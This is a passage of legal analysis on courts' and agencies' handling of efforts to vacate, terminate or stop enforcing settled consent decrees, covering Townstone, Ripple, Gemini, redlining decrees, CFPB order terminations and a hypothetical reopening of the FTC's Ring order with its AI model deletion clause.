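Neither party was still defending the judgment, so fourteen consumer, fair housing and civil rights groups asked to defend it as friends of the court, outsiders who may file arguments but are not parties. Townstone opposed their request, the CFPB took no position, and Valderrama granted it. The groups warned that companies would treat each new administration as a chance to renegotiate finished cases. Public Citizen wrote their brief, and its page *CFPB v. Townstone Financial* describes the likely result as a wave of motions to reopen judgments every time the presidency changes hands.

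They also pointed out that the earlier decisions granting joint motions came from cases in which the parties wanted to settle during an appeal, whereas the CFPB and Townstone wanted to undo a settlement.

Valderrama denied the motion on June 12, 2025, a week after *BLOM Bank*. In *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection v. Townstone Financial, Inc* (2025), his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, he accepted that courts have relaxed the test for some joint motions. He refused to relax it here because the alleged wrongdoing affected the public, so the case was not a private matter between two parties. In a footnote, he wondered whether judges can still relax the test for anyone after *BLOM Bank*, but he did not need to decide.

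He then held that nothing extraordinary had happened. His main reasons were:

- **Both sides chose to settle.** He wrote that the voluntary nature of the deal "cannot be overemphasized".
- **Only the leadership had changed.** The CFPB said that it was acting on what it had discovered in its files. He found this unpersuasive, noting that the agency had investigated and sued during Trump's first term.
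- **No court had ruled on the First Amendment defense.** The parties had settled instead of litigating it.
- **Granting the motion would invite more.** Any new administration could try to nullify a settlement because it thought the original case unwise or badly motivated. He called this "a Pandora's box the Court refuses to open".

The last reason is the strongest, since it would apply even if everything in Bishop's declaration were true. The point about Trump's first term is weaker. Bishop had suggested that staff gave the director incomplete information before she approved the suit, and the party of the president who appointed the director does not show whether they did. The groups replied that the missing information was irrelevant case law, and Valderrama did not resolve that dispute.

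The parties may also have been wrong to rely on ground (6). Newly discovered files showing agency misconduct seem to fall under grounds (2) and (3), and the judgment was less than five months old, well within the one-year deadline for those grounds. The parties' brief argued that they could still use ground (6), because the rule keeping it separate exists only to stop people from evading that deadline, and they had met it. *BLOM Bank* makes that argument hard to defend.

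Townstone had until November 2025 to try the other grounds. Its lawyer said after the ruling that they were evaluating their options, but there is no sign that either side filed again or appealed. Public Citizen's page and the note that the CFPB added to its archived announcement of the settlement both end with the refusal.

### SEC v. Ripple

On the day Valderrama ruled, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs made a similar request to a judge in New York. Much more money was at stake, and the judge had already found that Ripple broke the law.

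The SEC sued Ripple in 2020 for selling its digital token, XRP, without registering it as a security. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that the sales to institutions were illegal but that sales on public exchanges were not. In August 2024 she imposed a penalty of $125,035,150 and a permanent injunction against further violations. Both sides appealed.

The SEC filed its opening brief on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. Under new leaders, it agreed to give up the injunction and accept $50 million, and the other $75 million would go back to Ripple from escrow. The deal needed Torres's approval. Because she could not change the judgment while it was on appeal, the parties asked for an indicative ruling, in which a judge says what she would do if the appeals court sent the case back.

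The judge rejected the SEC and Ripple's request in May. They had not tried to meet the "heavy burden" for undoing an injunction, The Block reported in *US federal judge rejects SEC and Ripple's request for indicative ruling*.

In the renewed request, SEC and Ripple (2025) argued that exceptional circumstances did exist because the deal would spare two courts further work and leave Torres's legal rulings in place, changing only the remedies. They said ending the case would be consistent with the SEC's other actions, since it had set up a task force to write rules for crypto and dropped its cases against Coinbase and several other companies. They also cited cases in which appeals courts had approved changes to a judgment because a settlement depended on them.

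The SEC and Ripple's most useful precedent for a change of government was *NML Capital v. Argentina* (2016). A New York judge had barred Argentina from paying some bondholders while it refused to pay others. After a new president took office and offered to settle with the unpaid bondholders, the judge said he would lift the injunctions. The example fits poorly, though, because Argentina was the party under the injunctions and had started doing what they were meant to make it do. In Ripple's case, the change was at the SEC, not at the company under the injunction.

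Torres refused again on June 26. According to Protos' *Ripple's fine in SEC case shouldn't be reduced, says judge*, she wrote that she had issued the injunction because Ripple's willingness to push the boundaries made it likely to cross the line eventually. "None of this has changed," she wrote, adding that the parties hardly pretended otherwise. Blockworks' *Federal judge denies Ripple, SEC motion for indicative ruling* reported that she was also not persuaded that the deal served the public.

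Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, so the judgment stands in full. Holland & Knight lawyers Balthazor, Magee and Kernisky (2025) suggest in *Meta-Gaming Regulatory Enforcement as Litigation Strategy* that Ripple may have feared a worse precedent from the appeals court. Torres had good reason to hold Ripple to a penalty 2.5 times what the government wanted. She had weighed the evidence and decided that the law required the injunction, and the parties' later bargain did not show that she was wrong.

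Ripple would not have needed to make its request a year earlier, while its case was still pending. An agency can usually end a pending lawsuit by signing a stipulation with the defendant, which is how the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. The CFPB had dropped more than 20 lawsuits by mid-June 2025, according to Banking Dive. After a final judgment, an agency no longer has that option. Balthazor and colleagues conclude that a defendant who expects a friendlier administration may have reason to keep litigating, because settling early can lock in terms that the next officials would not have asked for. The same applies to AI companies, so a pending case against one is much less secure than a signed decree.

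### The Gemini ruling

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, tried to reopen a judgment on ground (5). In June 2022 it had sued the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini over allegedly misleading statements to CFTC staff about a proposed Bitcoin futures contract. Gemini settled in January 2025, shortly before trial, under a consent decree that required it to pay $5 million and permanently barred it from making false or misleading statements to the agency.

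In June 2025 Gemini complained to the CFTC's inspector general that it had settled under duress. In May 2026 the agency joined Gemini in asking the court to vacate the consent order. The CFTC admitted that its enforcement staff had fallen short of the standards expected of a litigant, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and Gemini Jointly Move to Vacate $5 Million Consent Order*. It also said that, given changes in digital asset policy, it should never have filed the complaint, according to The Block's *CFTC says it shouldn't have sued Gemini* (2026).

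The parties asked for less than those in Townstone had, perhaps because they had learned from that case. They agreed that Gemini would not get its $5 million back and challenged only the continuing order.

On October 15, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused a request by the CFTC and Gemini to undo their $5 million settlement. He held that learning something new about facts that already existed when the parties signed is not a significant change in circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Gemini’s $5 Million CFTC Consent Order in Force* (2026). He also noted that Gemini had defended itself for nearly three years before settling. The settlement stands even though the CFTC would not bring the case today, as Srinivasan (2026) pointed out in *US federal court rejects CFTC, Gemini bid to undo $5 million settlement*.

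Hellerstein's reasoning closes an easy way around the deadline for reopening a judgment because of new evidence or misconduct. The Gemini decree was 16 months old when the parties filed, which was past that deadline. If an agency could call a fresh look at its old files a "change", it could use ground (5) instead for any decree with a continuing duty, and most FTC settlements have several such duties.

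### Whether courts should hold an agency to a case it rejects

Townstone's supporters think the result is absurd. The government says it wronged a small company and wants to return the money, and a judge won't let it. The executive branch decides which cases to bring, and the CFPB could have dropped this one before judgment without anyone stopping it. An agency has no authority to punish lawful conduct, so the public gains nothing from a penalty for it. The CFPB and Townstone also argued that a settlement reached after seven years of investigation and litigation is weak evidence of consent, because a company with about ten employees may settle just to survive.

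The objection is strong where the agency has discovered real wrongdoing by its own staff, but much weaker where new officials simply disagree with the old ones. The two situations are hard to tell apart from the court filings. Officials who dislike a case will usually be able to find emails or memos that make their predecessors look biased, and a joint motion has no opponent to challenge their account. Friends of the court can file a brief, but they normally can't question witnesses or demand documents. When the CFPB announced the motion, before any judge had looked at the evidence, its acting director accused the agency of "persecuting" Townstone, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported.

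The court that entered a final judgment also has control over it. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order judges to reopen final judgments in private lawsuits. It would be odd if an agency could force a court to reopen a judgment just by changing its mind. A judge who refuses the agency's request does not force it to prosecute anyone, because the refusal only leaves the existing judgment in place.

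Reopening a judgment can harm the public beyond the precedent it sets. The groups in Townstone worried that the government could claw back payments that earlier decrees had sent to victims. Townstone involved no such payments, but if a court accepted the principle, people who received refunds under another decree could not be sure the money was theirs. Reopening a decree with no victims to repay can also do harm, because the company's rivals and customers may have relied on it to comply.

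The judges reached the right rule, but when an agency swears that its own staff abused their power, the judge should hold a hearing to find out whether they did, ideally with a lawyer appointed to argue the other side. Valderrama could have vacated the judgment for proven misconduct without opening the Pandora's box he feared, because a future agency would have had to prove the same thing. By relying on finality alone, he left a serious accusation undecided and gave the CFPB's critics and defenders equal reason to think they were right.

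### Analysis: a joint motion to lift the Ring order

Nobody has publicly asked a court to reopen the Ring order, so what follows is a prediction. Suppose that in 2027 the FTC and Ring jointly asked the court to lift the order's model deletion clause and its continuing duties to protect customers' privacy and report to the agency. Suppose also that they cited the AI Action Plan and called the order an undue burden on innovation.

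Reopening the deletion clause would achieve little. Its deadlines passed years ago, so if Ring complied, it has nothing left to delete. It could ask the judge to declare the clause satisfied, which ground (5) allows, but that would confirm the remedy rather than reverse it. If Ring certified that deletion was infeasible, it has already used the exception in the order. Lifting the clause would help Ring only if it still had a copy, and a judge deciding what is fair would have little sympathy for a company that had kept one.

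The continuing duties are worth more to the company, and they are the sort of thing ground (5) covers. The parties would still need a change that meets the *Rufo* test. Some reasons would work far better than others:

| Reason for the motion | Has anything changed since 2023? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC now thinks its complaint was weak | No, the complaint is the same | Refusal, as in Townstone and Gemini |
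| Deleting a model was out of proportion to the harm | No, Ring could have said so in 2023 | Refusal |
| The order conflicts with the AI Action Plan | Policy has changed, but not the facts or the law | Refusal |
| The Supreme Court rules that judges cannot order model deletion under Section 13(b) | Yes, the law | The judge might lift the deletion clause but keep the rest |
| A new federal privacy law conflicts with a duty in the order | Yes, the law | The judge changes that duty |
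| Ring redesigns its cameras so that employees can no longer view recordings | Yes, the facts, unless Ring planned this when it signed | The judge drops or narrows the duties on employee access |

The law on deletion clauses could realistically change, since no court has yet ruled on a contested one. In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), the Supreme Court used ground (5) to lift an injunction after changing its view of the law behind it. The FTC might still answer that a settling company can promise more than a court could order, and that Ring accepted the risk of a change in the law. *AMG Capital Management* does not count as a change because it predates Ring's order.

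The claim that the order burdens innovation would probably fail. The parties might argue that enforcing the order is now against the public interest, a ground that *Rufo* mentions, but they would need evidence of the harm, such as a product that Ring could not launch, and would have to explain why they did not foresee it. Ring signed an order that would outlast at least one presidential election, so it could hardly claim that a new administration was a surprise.

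Ground (6) would help Ring even less. Ring is part of one of the world's largest companies, has excellent lawyers, and chose to settle, so it would find it harder than Townstone to claim that litigation costs left it no choice. The alleged wrongdoing also affected the public more directly, because employees had access to videos from inside people's homes.

A refusal is not certain, for two reasons. Townstone, Ripple and Gemini are all decisions by trial judges, so none of them binds the federal court in Washington that issued the Ring order. The appeals court above it has also been more tolerant of agreed changes in at least one setting. In a 1993 ruling on the decree that broke up AT&T, it told the trial judge to defer to the Justice Department on uncontested changes unless he was exceptionally confident that they would harm competition. Ring and the FTC would surely cite that ruling. The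 best counterargument is that the case involved antitrust law, which has its own public interest test for settlements, and a decree that set out when its restrictions should end.

The judge would probably refuse to lift the whole order but might agree to drop one outdated duty, because the second half of the *Rufo* test requires a modification to be tailored to the changed circumstances. Several years of clean outside assessments would help the parties more than a declaration that the 2023 commission should never have sued.

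## When courts agree to end a decree early

A company and an agency that both want to end a decree can ask the judge for early termination, which releases the company from its remaining duties. Without challenging the case behind the decree, they can argue that it has achieved its purpose. Judges have granted these requests far more readily than the requests to undo judgments in Townstone, Ripple and Gemini.

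Vacating a judgment cancels it, which is how the CFPB hoped to return Townstone's penalty. Terminating a decree affects only the future, so the penalty stays paid, customers keep their refunds, and the court record still shows a judgment that was valid while it lasted. The U.S. Department of Justice relied on this distinction in its *Brief in Support of Motion to Terminate* (2026), filed in a case against Lakeland Bank. It argued that the parties in Townstone had wanted to erase a case the CFPB regretted bringing, while the department only wanted to close a case in which the bank had kept its promises.

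Ending a decree early cancels any duties that have not yet come due. A bank that had to run a program until 2028 can stop in 2025 if the decree ends then. Termination motions also usually ask the judge to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which bars the government from suing again over the same conduct. A later administration could not restore the decree and would have to find new violations to bring another case.

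Early termination normally rests on Rule 60(b)(5), and the company usually claims that it has satisfied the judgment. Courts do not require perfect performance. In *Peery v. City of Miami* (2020), a federal appeals court released Miami from a decree on its treatment of homeless people. It held that a party has substantially complied if it has achieved the decree's basic purpose and its lapses are unintentional and trivial. Under *Board of Education v. Dowell* (1991), a Supreme Court case about school desegregation, courts also consider whether the defendant is likely to return to its former practices.

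This test suits a new administration much better than the test for vacating, because officials don't have to criticize their predecessors or explain why they changed their minds. The agency is also often the only one outside the company that sees its compliance reports.

### The decrees that ended without a fight

Redlining means avoiding lending in neighborhoods because of their residents' race or national origin. The Justice Department under Biden reached 15 redlining settlements with lenders, according to National Mortgage News' *DOJ quietly axes more redlining settlements with lenders*. A typical decree ran for five years and required the lender to set up a fund to make mortgages cheaper in the neighborhoods it had avoided. The lender also had to place loan officers there, advertise, train its staff and report every year.

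In April 2025 Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability, which holds businesses responsible for practices that hurt one group more than others, even unintentionally. The order directed agencies to review consent orders that relied on the theory, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Holding the Department of Justice accountable to remedy alleged redlining in Newark* (2025). The Justice Department then began filing short, nearly identical motions to end redlining decrees. It did not base the motions on the executive order, which might not have helped anyway because the department's own Lakeland brief defines redlining as intentional.

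Trustmark National Bank's decree was among the first to end early. It dated from October 2021 and was due to end in October 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trustmark redlining consent order terminated* (2025). A federal court in Tennessee ended it on May 21, 2025, after the Justice Department and the CFPB filed an unopposed motion.

The largest of these settlements was with Trident Mortgage Company. The CFPB's *Unopposed Motion to Terminate Consent Order and Dismiss with Prejudice* (2025) stated that Trident had paid out its $18.4 million loan fund and its $4 million penalty. It covered everything else in one line, which said the company was "substantially in compliance". The agencies filed the motion on May 23, and the judge granted it on June 2, according to the docket in Gil (2026), *Consumer Protection Financial Bureau v. Trident Mortgage Company LP*. The ruling did not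 affect Trident's separate agreements with states. Trident had stopped doing business in 2022, so little lending was left to supervise.

Courts also ended the decrees against Ameris Bank, Cadence Bank and Patriot Bank within about three weeks. Patriot had not finished paying out its loan fund. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the Justice Department told the court the bank had committed to continuing the payments and would confirm when they were done. After the judge terminated the decree and dismissed the case, the court could no longer enforce that commitment as part of the decree.

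### ESSA Bank

On June 6, 2025, the department filed the same kind of motion for ESSA Bank & Trust, which it had accused of avoiding majority-Black and Hispanic neighborhoods in Philadelphia. Three days later, two fair housing organizations and POWER Interfaith, a network of religious congregations, asked to oppose it as friends of the court. The Public Interest Law Center, which helped represent them, gives its account of the case in *Holding the Department of Justice accountable to remedy alleged redlining in Philadelphia* (2025).

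ESSA had a good story to tell. It had spent its whole $2.92 million loan fund in two years. Judge Michael Baylson still refused, and Baylson's *Memorandum Re* (2025) is the fullest explanation any judge has given in these cases. His main points were:

- **The loan fund was only one term.** ESSA had spent $61,500 of the $125,000 it owed on community partnerships, and about $140,000 of $250,000 on advertising, education and outreach. The department could not decide afterwards that the fund was the part that mattered.
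- **Annual duties last all five years.** Two years of staff training, seminars and reports did not amount to substantial compliance with a promise to provide them for five.
- **Spending the money was not a change in the facts.** Everyone expected ESSA to spend it when they signed the decree, and *Rufo* ordinarily rules out relying on events that the parties foresaw.
- **Nobody showed that the change would last.** When Baylson asked, ESSA's lawyer could not say whether the bank would keep up its efforts without the decree.

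Baylson wrote that he could only speculate about the department's motives, but added that consent orders are "not mere policy statements" that a new administration can reverse at will.

His second point is open to criticism. If every annual duty counts as unmet until its last year, no company can substantially comply early, and the test adds nothing to the expiry date. The Justice Department later made a version of this argument in the Lakeland case, where it called the five-year term an estimate of how long the work would take. But the department could have written an early exit into ESSA's decree. As Baylson noted, its decrees against Union Savings Bank and BancorpSouth allowed termination once the lender had spent the loan fund, while ESSA's had no such clause.

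The refusal may also have achieved less than it seems. The decree expressly kept the court's power to enforce it for only two years, which ended three days after the department filed its motion. ESSA is still bound until 2028, but the department, which is responsible for complaining about any breach, has already tried to release it early.

### Lakeland Bank

Lakeland's case was weaker from the start because the bank had not spent all of its $12 million loan fund. The court signed the decree in September 2022, and the Justice Department moved to end it on May 28, 2025. Four days later, New Jersey Citizen Action Education Fund and the two fair housing groups from the ESSA case asked to oppose the motion. The department and the bank both tried to keep them out, and Judge Claire Cecchi did not let them in until December, according to the docket in Gil (2026), *United States v. Lakeland Bank*.

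The groups' opposition led the government to argue its case more fully. Its original motion was four pages long, but its February 2026 brief listed the branches Lakeland had opened, the seminars it had held and the money it had spent, and cited seven decrees that courts had ended early. Two of those terminations predated Trump's second term, including one in December 2022, under Biden, so early termination is not inherently partisan. Another of the seven decrees was BancorpSouth's, which Baylson had already distinguished because of its exit clause. In a reply brief, Public Interest Law Center (2025) dismissed the recent terminations as the product of "ministerial motions", meaning paperwork that a judge signs without much scrutiny.

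The government's brief gave no figures for how much Lakeland now lent in the neighborhoods it had avoided. Branches and seminars show effort, but the decree was meant to get people mortgages, so lending figures would have been much better evidence that the remedy had worked.

Cecchi denied the motion on July 31, 2026. "A promise to reach substantial compliance in the future is not substantial compliance," she wrote, as Banking Dive reported. Lakeland still had to pay out about $4.2 million of the fund and complete more than a year of advertising, seminars and branch maintenance. The bank complained of reputational harm and the cost of supervision. She answered that it had agreed to those burdens in exchange for settling the claims against it.

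The judge's refusal to end the Lakeland decree early was "without prejudice", according to InfoBytes' *District court denies early termination of redlining consent order* (2026), so the department may try again with better evidence. A second attempt may achieve little, because the first took 14 months to decide and the decree had 14 months left when she ruled. Provident, which bought Lakeland in 2024, says it will fulfill the original terms.

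### What explains the results

The table covers the seven redlining decrees that the Justice Department tried in 2025 to end early. The share of each term served is measured from the month or day of the decree to the ruling. The table omits Evolve Bank and Trust, whose decree ended in May 2025, because that case concerned what Evolve charged borrowers, not which neighborhoods it served. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court denies early termination of Lakeland Bank redlining consent order* (2026) includes that decree.

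| Lender | Share of five-year term served | Duties left | Who opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustmark | About 72% | 17 months of continuing duties | Nobody | Ended May 21, 2025 |
| Trident | 54% | 27 months of continuing duties, but the lender had closed | Nobody | Ended June 2, 2025 |
| Ameris | About 32% | 41 months of continuing duties; loan fund spent | Nobody | Ended May 20, 2025 |
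| Cadence | About 75% | 15 months; the bank says it had met all substantive terms | Nobody | Ended May 29, 2025 |
| Patriot | About 28% | 43 months of continuing duties and part of the loan fund | Nobody | Ended June 6, 2025 |
| ESSA | 42% | 35 months of continuing duties and about $174,000 of spending | Three outside groups | Refused July 23, 2025 |
| Lakeland | 77% | 14 months of continuing duties and about $4.2 million of the loan fund | Three outside groups | Refused July 31, 2026 |

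Both judges who refused cited unfinished duties, but those alone can't explain the pattern. A court released Patriot even though it had served the smallest share of its term and still owed part of its loan fund. Lakeland lost, though it had served at least as much of its term as any of the others.

The judge's politics don't explain it either. Judges appointed by George W. Bush, Trump and Biden ended decrees, and the two judges who refused were Bush and Obama appointees. The judge who refused in Townstone was a Trump appointee. The same federal court in Philadelphia considered Trident and ESSA within two months of each other. Both lenders had spent their loan funds, and the government gave nearly the same reasons in both cases.

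Every unopposed motion succeeded, and both opposed ones failed. If opposition made no difference, the chance of the two refusals falling on the two opposed motions would be one in 21. A busy judge who receives a short motion that both sides support, with a proposed order attached, has little reason to look up the outreach budget. In ESSA, by contrast, the groups that opposed the motion gave Baylson the argument he used about the loan fund and a reason to ask the bank for its figures.

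But seven cases is a small sample, and the groups chose which ones to fight. They may have picked the motions that were easiest to beat, and Lakeland's unfinished loan fund made it an obvious target. The two refusals are also not independent, since Cecchi cited Baylson's opinion. ESSA is the more useful test because its compliance looked as good on paper as that of several lenders the courts released. A better test would be strong opposition to releasing a lender that really had finished nearly everything, but there hasn't been one.

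The evidence suggests that opposition was necessary for a refusal in these cases, and that unfinished duties then gave the judge a legal reason. The speed of the first rulings is therefore important. The court ended Trident's decree ten days after the motion, before most people could have heard about the motion. The Justice Department still had ten redlining decrees in June 2025. One of them, against OceanFirst Bank, was still in force a year later, according to Gil (2026), although lawyers had expected the department to act on it.

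The FTC and Ring could argue that the Ring order had achieved its purpose, instead of calling it a mistake. The model deletion clause would have the same role in that argument as ESSA's loan fund, because it was the most prominent term, Ring had to finish it early, and both sides could say the case had really been about it. Baylson's reasoning would defeat the argument, because the duties to protect customers' recordings and report to the agency run for years. But somebody would probably need to make that point to the judge. Fair housing groups had local members who could describe what was happening in Newark. Ring's customers are scattered across the country, and a privacy organization such as EPIC would have to notice the motion and file quickly on their behalf.

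### Affinion and the modification clause

The Affinion decree shows how little a court may require when nobody objects. Affinion and related companies sold identity theft and credit monitoring products through banks. The CFPB accused them of unfair and deceptive practices, and in October 2015 a federal court in Connecticut entered a settlement requiring them to pay about $6.8 million to consumers and a $1.9 million penalty.

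The decree let any party ask the court to approve changes to it. On January 27, 2026, several defendants cited that clause in a motion to end the decree, with the CFPB's consent. According to the CFPB's *Affinion Group Holdings, Inc., Affinion Group Inc., Affinion Group, LLC, et al*, they said they had paid everything they owed and, to the best of their knowledge, had substantially complied with the rest of the decree. The judge granted the motion eight days later. His ruling, Bolden (2026), *Order*, is a single sentence that records the parties' consent and gives no reasons.

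This is probably the easiest early termination to defend. The decree was more than ten years old, consumers had received their money, and successor companies had taken over the defendants. Ending it was also harmless, unlike ending a young decree, because it had already achieved most of what it could.

The clause should not have made much difference. Lakeland's decree had a nearly identical one, and the Justice Department argued that refusing to end the decree early would deny the parties the flexibility they had bargained for. The clause lets a party ask the judge to end the decree early, but it doesn't specify when the judge should agree. Baylson cited an earlier appeals court ruling that such clauses only restate a power judges already have.

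An agency that wants a decree to last could write a more useful clause, requiring the parties to publish any joint motion to end the decree, file the company's compliance reports with it, and wait 60 days before the judge rules. This would give outsiders time to respond, which they did not have in Trident, without binding the judge to any result.

### The student loan settlement that shrank

A court can also keep a decree but cut it down. In May 2024 the CFPB sued the Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency (PHEAA), which manages student loans, and a group of trusts that owned many of the loans, alleging that they had failed to respond properly to borrowers who asked for help with payments, including during the pandemic. The two sides settled the same day. PHEAA would pay a $1.75 million penalty and the trusts $400,000, and borrowers would get nearly $3 million, according to Structured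 Finance Association's *CFPB Seeks $5M in Penalties Against Student Loan Servicers* (2024).

The investment firm PIMCO objected. Funds it managed owned notes issued by the trusts, so the cost of the settlement could reduce what its investors received. Judge Jennifer Wilson overruled the objection and entered the settlement on October 1, 2024. PIMCO appealed, and in January 2025 Wilson paused the payments to borrowers until the appeal was over.

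The appeals court sent the parties to a mediator that month, just after Trump took office. They agreed to a deal that kept the penalties and dropped nearly everything else. In its *Brief in Support of Joint Motion for Modification of Stipulated Judgments* (2025), the CFPB argued under ground (5) that the original duties were no longer fair to apply because they stood in the way of a settlement. It also said openly that the deal matched its new leaders' priorities, and that the court should defer to them.

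Wilson approved the change on December 8, 2025, six days after the brief. The *Modified Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania limits redress to borrowers who had asked for the 6% interest cap that federal law gives to people on military service. PHEAA must apply the cap retroactively, refund overpayments and correct credit reports. Other borrowers lost the redress they had been promised, and the companies no longer had to follow the detailed compliance plans. Wilson wrote that the new order was in the public interest but did not discuss the argument about priorities.

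Ripple and the SEC had also reached a deal during an appeal, but their judge rejected it. The cases probably came out differently for two reasons. First, Ripple's judge had ruled that the company broke the law and had chosen the penalty herself, while Wilson had only approved an agreement between the parties. Second, Wilson had acknowledged that PIMCO's appeal might succeed, in which case the CFPB could have lost everything the trusts had agreed to in the original settlement.

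PIMCO was the only outsider with a say in the case, and it wanted a smaller settlement. It had intervened, meaning it joined the case as a party, so it could appeal and take part in the mediation. The borrowers could do neither. The groups in ESSA were friends of the court, who cannot appeal. They told Baylson that they had not tried to intervene because the standard for intervening was so high.

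An AI company's investors could use the same tactic against a model deletion order if the judge let them intervene. The company could then get a pause without fighting the order, and negotiate with a new administration while it still had the model.

### Police agreements that no judge had signed

The Justice Department didn't need to meet any of these tests in Louisville and Minneapolis, because it acted before the agreements became decrees. It had investigated the two cities' police after officers killed Breonna Taylor in Louisville and George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, and reported patterns of excessive force and racial discrimination. It filed a proposed decree with Louisville on December 12, 2024, and one with Minneapolis on January 6, 2025, but neither judge had signed by the time Trump took office.

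On May 21, 2025, after several delays, the department moved to dismiss both cases. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs its civil rights division, called the agreements overbroad and said they would take control of the police away from local communities. As in the SEC's case against Coinbase, there was no final judgment to prevent dismissal. Judge Paul Magnuson dismissed the Minneapolis case within a week, and Judge Benjamin Beaton dismissed the Louisville case at the end of December.

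Timing made the difference here, and it was partly luck. Cecchi signed Lakeland's decree the day after the parties filed it, and Baylson signed ESSA's in nine days. Police decrees are longer and cost cities far more, so a judge has good reason to spend weeks reviewing one. If an agency files a complicated settlement with a court in the last weeks of a presidency, the next administration will probably decide whether it survives.

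Minneapolis is still bound by a 2023 settlement with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights, which had done its own investigation. A state judge approved the settlement and can enforce it. It covers many of the same subjects as the abandoned federal agreement, including the use of force, stops and searches, and it has an independent evaluator. The federal government was not a party to the settlement and could not end it. Mayor Jacob Frey also promised to carry out the reforms in the federal agreement.

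Louisville had no state settlement to fall back on. On the day the Justice Department moved to drop its case, Mayor Craig Greenberg published a local reform plan called Community Commitment, which takes many of its terms from the federal agreement and provides for an outside monitor. The city adopted the plan voluntarily, so if a later mayor abandons it, no judge can order the city to resume it.

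## Orders that an agency terminates or stops enforcing

The Justice Department tried for 14 months to persuade a judge to release Lakeland Bank, and failed. The CFPB released Toyota's lending arm from about $42 million in customer refunds with a two-page document that one person signed. The CFPB had issued the Toyota order itself and is run by a single director, so it needed neither a judge's approval nor a vote.

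The CFPB ended or softened settled orders throughout 2025, providing the largest recent body of evidence on how new officials treat old settlements. None of these orders concerned AI, but like many AI orders, they usually combined an immediate requirement with duties that lasted for years.

### A power with no test attached

The FTC can reopen an order only if conditions have changed or the public interest requires it, which gives critics at least some grounds to object. The CFPB's statute has no such test. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Hearings and adjudication proceedings*, the agency may "modify, terminate, or set aside" an order at any time, with whatever notice it thinks proper, until a company's appeal reaches a court. Companies can't appeal orders they consented to, so the CFPB keeps this power over consent orders indefinitely.

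The same section bars courts from reviewing or suspending the CFPB's orders, except in a company's own appeal or when the agency asks a court to enforce one. A customer who lost a refund when an order was canceled could argue that the bar covers orders but not their cancellation. Nobody seems to have made that argument, and the CFPB calls its cancellations orders too.

Eric Halperin, who ran enforcement at the CFPB until February 2025, told WTOP in *Trump's CFPB Has Dropped More Than 20 Cases* (2025) that the agency had never terminated a settlement in its roughly 14 years before 2025. That may be slightly overstated, since an undated Auto Finance News report describes an earlier order that capped the markups on Toyota's car loans. Once Toyota was free of that order, it planned to raise its caps.

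### Two counts of the same orders

From January 31 to December 31, 2025, the CFPB terminated or modified an order or issued a no-action letter (a written promise not to enforce) in 22 public cases, according to its *2025 Enforcement lookback*. Over the same period, it dropped or withdrew from 19 lawsuits.

Three advocacy groups, Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, published a longer list in July 2026. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026) puts the number of orders at "at least 23" but has 24 entries. These include Townstone, where the judge refused to undo the settlement, and Affinion, whose decree ended in February 2026, after the CFPB's count had closed. Without those two, the list has 22 entries, the same as the agency's number. The CFPB's summary doesn't name its cases, so the two sets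 could still differ, but the match is unlikely to be chance.

The groups' list of 23 dropped lawsuits also matches the agency's 19 without the one that the CFPB dropped in 2026 and the three that were petitions to make lenders hand over documents.

Of the 22 orders, 18 were administrative, and the CFPB ended 17 of them and amended the other. Courts had entered the remaining four. Judges ended the decrees against Trustmark and Trident and reduced the student loan settlement. The decree against the mortgage lender Draper & Kramer stayed in force, but the CFPB promised not to enforce it.

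Neither list gives the number of old orders that the CFPB left alone, so the lists can't be used to estimate how likely an order was to be cancelled.

### What each company escaped

The table shows nine of the orders, using the CFPB's notices and case pages and reporting by Banking Dive and Bloomberg Law.

| Company | Age of the order when the CFPB acted | Already paid | What the company escaped |
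|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Motor Credit | 18 months | At most a small part of $48 million in refunds | About $42 million in refunds, and its compliance duties |
| Navy Federal Credit Union | 8 months | Unknown share of $80.7 million in refunds | The rest of the refunds, and a ban on the disputed fees |
| Wise | 3½ months | Unclear | $1.98 million of a $2.025 million penalty |
| Fay Servicing | 10 months | $2 million penalty and $3 million for borrowers | Compliance duties |
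| Apple | 11 months | $25 million penalty | More than four years of compliance duties |
| U.S. Bank (frozen benefit cards) | 21 months | $15 million penalty and refunds | More than three years of compliance duties |
| Citibank | 23 months | $24.5 million penalty and $1.37 million in refunds | Three years of compliance duties |
| Regions Bank | 34 months | $50 million penalty, and payments under its refund plan | Duties with no end date |
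| Draper & Kramer | Under 4 months | $1.5 million penalty | Monitoring and enforcement, but not the decree itself |

### Navy Federal and Toyota

Navy Federal is the largest credit union in the country, and most of its members are service members, veterans and their families. Two days after the 2024 election, it settled the CFPB's claim that it had charged overdraft fees to people whose accounts showed enough money when they paid. It agreed to pay a $15 million penalty and refund at least $80.7 million.

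The two sums had very different deadlines under the CFPB's *Navy Federal Credit Union Consent Order* (2024). The penalty was due within ten days. The refunds had to pass through several steps:

1. Within ten days, Navy Federal had to reserve the money or put it in a separate account.
2. Within 60 days, it had to send the CFPB a refund plan.
3. The agency's enforcement director had to state that he did not object to the plan. He had no deadline.
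4. Navy Federal then had 45 days to pay.

The plan was due on January 6, 2025, two weeks before Trump took office. Halperin, the enforcement director, resigned in February after Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting head, ordered the whole agency to stop work. If nobody approved the plan, no refunds became due.

Vought terminated the order on July 1. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) cancels by number the two paragraphs on setting aside and paying the refunds. It also waives any past noncompliance and gives no reason. Two CFPB employees told National Mortgage News that Navy Federal had asked to be released from the order.

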